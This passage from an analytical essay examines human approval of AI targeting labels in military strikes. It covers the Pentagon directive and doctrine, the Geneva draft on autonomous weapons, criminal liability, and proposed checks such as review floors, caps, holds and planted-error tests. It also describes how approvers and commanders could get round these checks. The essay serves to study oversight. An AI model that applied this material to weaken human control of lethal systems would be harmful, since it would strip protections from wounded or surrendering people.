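| British military manual | "substantial doubt" | Hold back if the doubt is serious, and review the target as information changes |
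| NATO targeting doctrine | "reasonable certainty" that the target is "a valid military objective" | Identify the target positively just before the attack |
| Pentagon targeting doctrine (April 2026) | "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" | In future, watch what the software does |

According to Just Security, nobody has formally defined "appropriate levels of human judgment". The US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level changes with the environment. The time available to engage is one factor. Considering time is sensible for a system that shoots down incoming missiles, but in the farm track case a commander could shorten the time for each review and then wrongly call a lower level of judgment appropriate.

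The directive also requires anyone who authorises the use of autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons to act with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, according to Garamone's report for the Department, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). This requirement applies to a person whose approval such a weapon needs.

NATO's wording is closer to a usable test. Staff could read "valid military objective" as requiring that the man is still able to fight, but they may not. Sari cites the researcher Ekelhof's observation that a single intelligence source can sometimes satisfy the formal procedure for positive identification without showing that the target is lawful.

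The Pentagon approved its latest targeting doctrine in April 2026 but has not published it. *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, quotes several passages. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop" and predicts a move to a human on the loop, where software acts while people monitor it. It adds that adversaries' progress and the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems".

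The same doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix states that automation doesn't replace human thinking. The doctrine also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but, according to The Straits Times, doesn't supply them. A prediction in doctrine doesn't authorise any particular weapon, but officers train and plan from these documents, and this one prepares them for a smaller human role.

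President Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 in a memorandum of 5 June 2026. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that the Pentagon had 90 days, until 3 September, to issue the update and must review the directive every year after that. As of early December, there appears to be no public report that the update exists. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued the update without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine, so it is unknown whether the rules on human approval have changed.

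CSIS argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon adopted that view in the update, a decision-support system like Maven might have to meet the directive's requirements even though it doesn't fire weapons itself.

### The Geneva draft and the human approver

The main international talks on lethal autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts has been drafting elements of a possible agreement. Its June 2026 text covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" with no action by their operator.

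A decision-support system with a human approver falls outside this definition because the software doesn't engage anyone. An August 2024 draft also included systems that "support the accomplishment of these tasks", which might have covered some targeting software, but the next draft, in November, omitted those words. Under the current text, a weapon is also not autonomous if the people responsible for the attack determine the specific target or group of targets.

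It is unclear how much thought a person must give to a target to "determine" it. An earlier version, from March 2026, required a person to "choose" it. Suppose the approver with the still image takes two seconds to accept the boxes around all three soldiers. On a generous reading, he has determined the targets, although the software found, boxed and ranked them. Some delegations raised this problem of a person approving what the machine proposes without properly considering it.

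Sari considers the objection valid. He would define autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets, and read "select" to include the whole process from finding candidates to the final choice. That should make it harder for a manufacturer to escape the definition by adding a button. The definition would not cover headquarters software with no weapon attached. Its users would still have to obey Articles 41 and 57, because existing law applies whether or not states agree on a new instrument.

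The draft requires human judgment and control, but not constant direct control, over the weapons it covers. It also calls for "assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari points out that this could mean that a person has to make each legal assessment, or only that a person has to answer for it. An approver who never sees the fighter's condition would not meet the stricter reading but might meet the looser one.

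### What states agreed in November 2026

States met from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the draft. They gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal force, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that this fell short of appeals from the UN and many countries to start negotiating binding rules.

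Some delegations objected to "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. Anews reports that the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules within a fairly short time. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The convention has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. A month earlier, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, which decides by vote, had backed a call to negotiate an instrument.

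### The case for binding rules and the case against

The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. It accepts that machines may do technical work but maintains that humans must decide whether an attack is lawful. It argues that whether a person is protected depends on context and values, which developers can't reduce to a target profile. Anyone who activates an autonomous weapon must therefore assess every strike it might make, which is realistic only if the targets, the area and the time are tightly limited.

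Sari objects that the person who activates such a weapon can't verify targets that nobody has found yet. If verification must concern the specific person about to be hit, and only humans may do the legal part of it, every autonomous weapon would be unlawful, which the ICRC doesn't claim. Sari concludes that the Protocol requires people to achieve certain results but leaves them free to use machines to do so.

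Sari is right that a treaty can bind people without requiring them to do each step themselves, but his argument permits delegation only to a machine that can do the task. No one has published evidence that a machine can judge whether a fighter is out of combat. The ICRC's proposal would avoid this problem for autonomous weapons by barring their use against people. But it would still allow a person to approve strikes with the help of a decision-support system, and that person would still face the question of how software should recognise a wounded fighter.

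Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, asked for one year of negotiations on a binding protocol. The three groups fear unlawful killings, biased algorithms and a loss of accountability. They also argue that delay is harmful because armies are already deploying these weapons and will find them harder to give up later. They say some states have used the consensus rule to prevent progress.

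The opponents have long argued that existing law already regulates autonomous weapons. In the Geneva talks, delegations that wanted a narrow definition warned that a broad one could restrict weapons that armies already use lawfully, such as homing missiles. Several also objected that "human judgment and control" is vague, that delegations understand it differently, and that it doesn't clearly reflect an existing rule. The objection about vagueness is fair, and it applies equally to the phrase "appropriate levels" in the American directive, which isn't binding outside the United States.

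Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer, argues in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, thinks rationally and controls his emotions. He says real soldiers are tired, frightened and biased, so a machine might obey the law better than they do.

The evidence on human approvers gives Heller some support. Reitz's students judged a wounded man differently when his nationality changed, and participants in the drone simulation abandoned correct answers after receiving random advice. But these failures don't show that software performs well. Heller's argument would justify removing the approver only if software recognised surrender and incapacity more reliably than trained people with the same video and enough time. Until someone tests that, his argument gives more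 reason to distrust hurried approvals than to remove human approval.

### What a prosecutor must show

If the approver authorises a strike that kills a fighter who was out of combat, the attack may have been unlawful even if no one committed a crime. Under Article 41, its lawfulness depends on whether she should have recognised his condition, but criminal liability usually depends on what she knew.

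Under Article 85 of the Protocol, attacking such a fighter is a grave breach only if the attacker acts wilfully and "in the knowledge that he is hors de combat", and kills or seriously injures him. The International Criminal Court's rules require that the accused was "aware of the factual circumstances that established this status". If the approver saw the man drop his rifle and raise his hands, then to prove knowledge a prosecutor would have to show only that she understood what he was doing, not that she reached the right legal conclusion. The Apache crew in Iraq had that kind of knowledge, because before killing the men they reported that the men wanted to surrender.

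The approver with the still image never saw the man fall, so a prosecutor would struggle to prove that he knew of any wound. A worse display therefore makes his defence easier. If he looked away to avoid finding out, some national courts might treat that as knowledge. Judges at the International Criminal Court have interpreted its general rule on intent more strictly and held that accepting a risk isn't enough.

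Suppose an approver knows that 4.7% of labelled fighters are out of combat and approves 100 labels without checking. If the cases are independent, the chance that all 100 fighters are still active is less than 1%. She can be almost certain that she is approving an attack on at least one protected person, yet she would expect the strike on any one man to be lawful. Prosecutors normally have to prove knowledge about a particular victim, and it is unclear whether near-certainty about the group would be enough.

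Failing to take precautions is not a separate war crime in the court's statute, but her own army can still discipline her for it. Under American military law, for example, a soldier can be punished for neglecting a duty through carelessness. The state also remains responsible under international law for what its forces do. Neither punishment for neglect nor the state's responsibility requires proof that she knew the man was wounded.

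### When blame moves to the commander

The Geneva draft provides that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine, but this leaves open which person bears it. The Pentagon's new targeting doctrine makes commanders responsible for the "priorities, effects, and timing" of operations in their area, according to The Straits Times. If a commander's schedule gave the approver 20 seconds, the commander is responsible for that schedule under his own service's doctrine, although criminal guilt requires more than this responsibility.

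The best-known route is command responsibility. A military commander can be guilty if he knew or should have known that his troops were committing crimes and failed to take the necessary and reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The case against him requires that the troops committed a crime, although "should have known" makes it sound easier to prove than the case against the approver. If the pace kept the approver from knowing that the man was wounded, she may have committed no crime, and the commander then cannot be guilty of failing to prevent or punish one by her.

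A prosecutor could instead charge the commander with committing the crime through another person, even if that person is innocent. The case would then depend on what the commander himself knew. Suppose assessments after the first week show that follow-up strikes keep hitting wounded men, and his lawyers tell him that approvers have no time to check. If he keeps the same pace, he can't claim he thought the system was working. The prosecutor would still have to connect that general knowledge to the people who were killed.

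An order to approve every label after a first strike, whatever the fighters' condition, could be a separate crime, because the law forbids ordering that there be no survivors or fighting on that basis. A prosecutor would have to prove that the order meant there should be no survivors, but not what the commander knew about each fighter. A demand for 120 approvals an hour is not by itself an order to kill the wounded, even if it has that effect.

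Responsibility becomes even harder to assign when the target changes after approval. In an example from Just Security, a commander sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and the drones search for them one by one. If the drones then attack unlawfully, it is unclear whether the commander could be held to account, since he approved an attack on the original formation. The same uncertainty would arise if he had approved an attack on three soldiers and a drone found and attacked one of them lying in a ditch.

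## Which changes would make the review a real check

Prosecutors and investigators can act only after a strike, but changes to the review could protect a fighter who is out of combat before one happens. Campaigners, researchers and army instructors have suggested several changes. Nobody appears to have tested any of them in cases involving such fighters, so the evidence comes mostly from studies of drivers, pathologists and office workers.

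### A minimum of five seconds

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US policy group, wants Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the strike. Operational commanders could waive the rule when a mission demanded it, with notice to Congress. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, by the policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik, applies this minimum to strikes on people and on platforms such as boats. It exempts systems that destroy incoming munitions such as mortar rounds. Trophy and Iron Fist, for example, stop rockets and anti-tank missiles within milliseconds.

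The minimum review time is meant to prevent reviews in which the approver only has time to read a score. ARI calls it a precondition for oversight, not a guarantee, because operators also need training, better displays and commanders who expect them to question the software. Commanders could require longer reviews for especially ambiguous types of target, which would include a man lying still.

ARI bases the number mainly on research about drivers taking over from automated cars. It concludes that people need at least about three seconds to grasp a scene and gain little after seven. *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017), the main study it cites, supports a longer minimum. In the study, 34 people watched animated motorway videos lasting 1 to 20 seconds. After each video, they placed the surrounding cars on a map and marked whether each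 was going slower than, faster than or at the same speed as their own.

Participants' counts of the cars stopped improving at about 7 seconds and their judgments of the cars' positions at about 12, but their judgments of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. An observer has to watch for change over time to judge speed, and often to judge a motionless man's condition. Lu and colleagues also point out that participants mostly had to perceive the cars, without working out which ones mattered.

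Other driving research gives a wide range of times. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites one study in which drivers reacted most safely with seven seconds' warning and another in which drivers were most aware with 16 to 30 seconds. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* gives about eight seconds for noticing hazards that are not yet obvious.

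People can recognise an obvious sign much faster. According to MIT CSAIL's *Study measures how fast humans react to road hazards*, they detect and react to a hazard within about 0.4 to 0.6 seconds of a single glance. Lu and colleagues cite an older experiment in which radiologists found 70% of the obvious cancers and 30% of the subtle ones after seeing each X-ray for a quarter of a second. With unlimited time, they found 98% and 74%.

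Five seconds may therefore be enough to see that a man standing in the open has his hands up, if the approver is already looking at him and the picture is clear. It is unlikely to be enough for the man by the ditch, whose hands might not come into view for two minutes.

ARI also gives a reason for not waiting much longer, but it concerns old data. In research on combat identification, identification got worse when soldiers' positions reached the display about ten seconds late. An approver who watches live video for ten more seconds, however, gets newer information.

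A floor this low would slow approvals very little. Four approvers spending five seconds on each label could still review 2,880 an hour, and the 20-second reviews that sources described in Gaza would easily meet it. An approver could also get around the rule by reading the next case while the clock ran. ARI intends the floor to make human approval the default, but a delay doesn't require anyone's approval, so Congress would also have to write that requirement into the law.

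Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole* (2026), by the researcher Khyati Singh, proposes a "Time Test" in which legal reviews would set realistic standards, instead of a fixed number, for how long a person needs to assess a strike. An army could find such a standard by copying Lu's method. It would show approvers videos of wounded and unhurt soldiers, cut to different lengths, and find the length at which their judgments stop improving.

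### Caps on labels and a pause when time runs out

A cap on the number of labels per approver would protect review time more directly. If a careful review takes five minutes and each approver keeps a fifth of her time free for sudden bursts, she can review 9.6 labels an hour. Four approvers could handle about 38 of the 120 labels in the earlier example, so the commander would have to give up the other 82 or find nine more approvers. No army seems to have published a trial of such a cap, so the case for it rests on this arithmetic.

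Hill and Gerras (2026), who teach at the US Army War College, describe how people could get around the cap. They expect overloaded decision-makers to bundle several recommendations into one decision, defer to the software, or change its settings without permission. The cap should count people rather than labels, because otherwise a team could triple its pace by putting three soldiers under each label. It should also apply to short periods, because an approver who receives ten labels in five minutes is within an hourly limit of ten but has only 30 seconds for each.

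Any cap leaves some labels unreviewed when their time runs out. If "hold" were the default, the system wouldn't strike in those cases. Systems with a human in the loop already work this way, so the change matters most for systems with a human on the loop. A useful hold would also keep the drone watching and return the case to the queue. Otherwise the approver may feel she has to choose between striking the man and losing him.

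Some lawful targets will escape during a hold, and some of those will kill people later. The commander may also undermine the hold by treating every expired case as a failure, because approvers would then learn to press "accept" just before the deadline.

A hold can fail even when everyone means to respect it, so whoever can release it has to know exactly what the system will do next. The second Patriot accident of 2003 is an example. After the battery shot down the British Tornado, the US Army put its launchers on standby so that nothing would fire without a deliberate human step. According to ARI, which draws on John Hawley's history of the Patriot, a tactical director later ordered launchers to "ready" status, meaning only to prepare them, but the change set off an automatic engagement.

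### The approver's judgment before the label

Hiding the label until the approver has recorded her own judgment is meant to reduce deference to the software. The screen could mark the man with a plain outline and no score. She would enter "active", "out of combat" or "can't tell", and then see the label. If she then changed her answer, she would give a reason.

Some evidence suggests that the order matters. In an experiment that *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports, participants estimated a quantity after seeing a number that could mislead them, called an anchor. Some saw the anchor before the background information, and others saw it afterwards. The researchers measured its pull as follows:

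anchoring index = |estimate − anchor| ÷ |true value − anchor|

A value of 0 means that the participant repeated the anchor. The average was 0.51 when the anchor came first and 0.68 when it came later, so an early anchor influenced estimates more. The paper reports a difference of 0.52 standard deviations, but its averages and their spread imply about 0.8, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The participants were also estimating numbers, not looking at people.

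People who make their own judgment before seeing an automated label can still defer to the label afterwards. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own estimates and then saw an AI system's. On average, their final estimates gave the AI's about half the weight, and time pressure increased its influence. An approver who first thinks the man by the ditch is wounded may still change her mind when the label appears. But her first answer would be on record, and a command could bar her from changing an answer of "out of combat" without new evidence from the video.

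There may be another reason to hide the label. Hill and Gerras mention research by Shane Schweitzer and others in which people judged job applicants to be less human when they heard that an algorithm, rather than a human analyst, had selected them. If this also happens with targets, an approver who knows that software picked out the man may find it easier to dismiss signs that he is hurt.

Hiding the label works less well if the queue contains only people the software has labelled as threats, because the approver then knows the label before she looks at the case. The command could mix in people the software hasn't labelled, but if they made up a fifth of all cases, approvers would have 25% more cases to review.

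### A live view and a direct question

An approver who has only a still image needs more evidence before any change in the order of the review can help. A separate live view, without boxes or scores, would show whether the targeted man is moving and where his hands are. The approver should also be able to replay the man's fall and ask the drone crew for another angle.

The approval screen could include direct questions about surrender and wounds, such as "Have you seen his hands since he fell?" To answer that, the approver has to look at the evidence of the fallen man's condition. If the question is only "Is this a valid target?", the approver may just check the uniform and the rifle. The possible answers should include "can't tell", and choosing it should lead to a longer look.

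The closest evidence comes from *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), which tested a workflow that divides a complex decision into visible steps. The workflow could help when a task was hard and the AI's advice was misleading, especially if people explicitly considered each step. But people who made a mistake at one step could then reject good advice. An approver might similarly mistake a shadow for blood and reject a correct threat label on a fighter who is about to shoot.

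If the question adds a minute to each review and the command reviews 120 labels an hour, it needs two more approvers. It also needs enough drones to keep watching the people on the list, and these could cost more than the approvers.

With practice, an approver could answer "no signs" as automatically as he now presses "accept". To make this harder, the screen could require him to mark the moment in the video that supports his answer, so that someone else can check it later. Singh's proposed "Comprehension Test" would also help, because operators would have to explain why the software recommends a target and what it can't distinguish, such as a fighter with a weapon from a civilian with a shovel. In the farm track case, the approver would have to know that the software doesn't distinguish a wounded soldier from an unhurt one.

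### Labels only for objects

An army could use automated threat labels only on objects such as vehicles and missile launchers, not on people. If a tank's crew climbed out with their hands raised, the label would stay on the tank and the system would not mark the crew as threats. Someone could still propose a strike on a soldier, but a person would have to find and look at him first.

The ICRC (2026) renewed its call for binding rules on autonomous weapons after the November talks in Geneva. A limit on labels would extend its proposed ban on weapons that target people to decision-support systems. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). States haven't agreed to negotiate one, but an army could still adopt the limit for its own software.

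This change would add a lot of work in a war where small groups of infantry do much of the fighting, because staff would again have to search the video for soldiers themselves. They might also identify people less carefully if they were tired or inexperienced.

The easiest way to evade the limit would be to label the rifle of the man by the ditch. Because a rifle is an object, a box around it would put him back on the list. A commander could also claim to be aiming only at a truck when its wounded driver lay beside it, much as Admiral Bradley reportedly said he was targeting the boat and its drugs. The limit would therefore need a second rule, that a label on an object doesn't count as a judgment about anyone in or near it.

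### How to find out whether the approvers are checking

The most direct test is to insert labels that are known to be wrong. In an exercise with recordings, the organisers would know each soldier's condition, either because actors played the soldiers or because someone examined the real fighters afterwards. They would measure how often the approvers caught wrong labels on surrendering or badly wounded soldiers, and how often the approvers rejected correct labels.

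The test needs enough wrong labels to show how often the team misses them. A team that catches all 10 could have been lucky and still miss about a quarter of such cases in general. If it catches 60 out of 60, the organisers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5%. The wrong labels should also be about as rare as in real operations, because people search less carefully for things they seldom find. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a test with 60 wrong labels needs 1,200 cases, or 100 hours of five-minute reviews. Twelve approvers could finish it in a little over eight hours each, though the organisers would learn about the team as a whole and little about any one member.

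Commanders already have an easier figure to collect, the override rate:

override rate = (wrong labels caught + right labels rejected) ÷ all labels

A low override rate may mean that the software is excellent or that the approvers accept whatever it proposes. Very different teams can also have the same rate, as these invented results from 1,000 labels show.

| Team | Wrong labels | Wrong labels caught | Right labels rejected | Override rate | Share of wrong labels caught |
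|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 0 | 5% | 100% |
| B | 50 | 5 | 45 | 5% | 10% |
| C | 400 | 50 | 0 | 5% | 12.5% |

A commander who sees only the override rate can't tell the three teams apart. Team A makes no errors. Team B fails to reject 45 of the 50 wrong labels, and 90% of the labels it does reject are correct. Team C works after a first strike, when many of the labelled fighters are wounded, and it approves 350 strikes on protected people.

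The override rate also changes when people know that someone is watching it. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes an experiment in which workers followed AI recommendations less when an HR evaluator could see how much they relied on them. The drop was equivalent to overruling 14% of the recommendations that unobserved workers had accepted. If a command demanded more overrides, approvers could meet the demand by rejecting easy cases, without checking any more carefully for wounded fighters.

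Hill and Gerras use an episode of the television comedy *I Love Lucy* to illustrate the danger. Two women can't keep up with the chocolates they have to wrap, so they eat some and hide others in their clothes. The supervisor sees that no unwrapped chocolates have got through and speeds up the conveyor belt. A commander who sees an empty queue and a low override rate might likewise decide that the approvers can handle more labels.

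Time per decision is worth recording, but the average can mislead. A team that spends 20 seconds on half its labels and 9 minutes 40 seconds on the other half averages five minutes. A case can also be open while nobody is looking at it, so the log should record whether the approver played the video. Asking approvers whether they had enough time isn't enough to show that they did. In Lu's experiment, participants' answers to that question had no significant correlation with how well they did.

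Investigators will need to reconstruct what the approver could have seen. In a hypothetical case from ARI, a naval intelligence officer has time to read only a 94% confidence score before she authorises a strike, and the system logs her approval. That log would prove only that she approved the strike. A better log would keep the video as she saw it, the age of the label, her first judgment, any warnings and every change to the settings. Hill and Gerras list settings that overloaded staff might change, including the time allowed for a response, the amount of information displayed and the decisions the software may make alone.

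War on the Rocks illustrates the purpose of such records with a mistaken US strike in Kabul in 2021. Reviewers reconstructed what the analysts had seen and what they had assumed, which gave the military a chance to correct its procedures. The commentary warns that reviewers can't do this if nobody can follow how an AI system arrived at a target. Logs also achieve little if only the command can read them, since it has reasons to keep embarrassing results secret.

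The test results could influence what armies buy. ARI wants developers to document a system's training data, known failures and unsuitable uses before the Pentagon awards a contract. If nobody has tested a system on wounded or surrendering soldiers, the developer should record that in the document, and the people who approve strikes should know about it.

### When delay costs lives

People on the approver's own side can die while a careful review is under way. If a mortar crew is firing six rounds a minute at a platoon, another 30 rounds would land during a five-minute review. No commander should accept that delay to satisfy a rule written for cases like three men walking along a farm track.

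But when a fighter's actions make the decision urgent, they usually also make it easier. If the approver can see a man dropping shells into a mortar, she can tell within seconds that he is able to fight and hasn't surrendered. It is harder to judge the people beside him, such as a crew member who was hit earlier and is lying next to the mortar. The law may allow a strike on the mortar despite the danger to the wounded man, but it doesn't allow the attackers to aim at him. A waiver for troops in danger should therefore depend on what a particular target is doing. If it covered a whole district for a day, commanders could use it for every label on the list.

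An opponent may also refuse to wait. ARI concedes that even a five-second delay would be a disadvantage if China or Russia fielded weapons that engage at machine speed. War on the Rocks accepts that armies can't keep their present form of review at that pace, but argues that restraint holds alliances together and sustains public support for a war. ARI's concern applies when two forces are racing to fire first, since a few seconds may decide who survives. The man in the farm track case isn't racing anyone, so the argument for restraint applies there, and another minute of watching gives the enemy little advantage.

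Hill and Gerras object more broadly that putting people into very fast systems makes the systems worse without giving people real control. Human delays leave later recommendations out of date, and the shortcuts people take to catch up create new errors. Approvers end up ratifying what the machine proposes while everyone claims that a human decided. Hill and Gerras think lethal decisions by AI without human intervention are probably inevitable, and suggest that a system designed to weigh risks to people might produce more compassionate decisions than a hurried human would.

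Hill and Gerras offer no experiment on military approvers, but their account of the shortcuts is plausible and fits some of the reports from Gaza. It is a strong objection to placing one person at the end of a queue that never stops, but a weaker one to a cap or a hold, because it assumes that the people making decisions can't take more time. An attacker with a drone over three men who threaten nobody can often take more time. Handing the decision to software would remove the delay without solving the original problem, since no published test shows that software can recognise a man who is out of combat.

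The objection to human review is most convincing for defence against missiles and shells. A projectile may arrive too fast for a person to act, and it can't surrender. As War on the Rocks points out, automated air defences also work within a narrow range of conditions that people set in advance. Letting these defences fire without review doesn't require allowing unreviewed strikes on soldiers.

The exemption still depends on the label being right. The crew of the Patriot battery that killed the two British airmen in 2003 mistakenly believed they were firing at an incoming missile, so the exemption that ARI proposes might have applied to them. ARI uses the same accident to argue for a minimum delay. It says the time from detection to impact was less than ten seconds, whereas the British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. If the inquiry is right, a five-second minimum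 delay would have made no difference even without the exemption.

Congress could narrow the exemption by limiting it to systems that engage only munitions and by requiring tests of how often those systems mistake aircraft for missiles. A strike on the people who fired a missile would still need a review. Even if they were attacking a minute earlier, some of them may be wounded or surrendering by the time a weapon reaches them.
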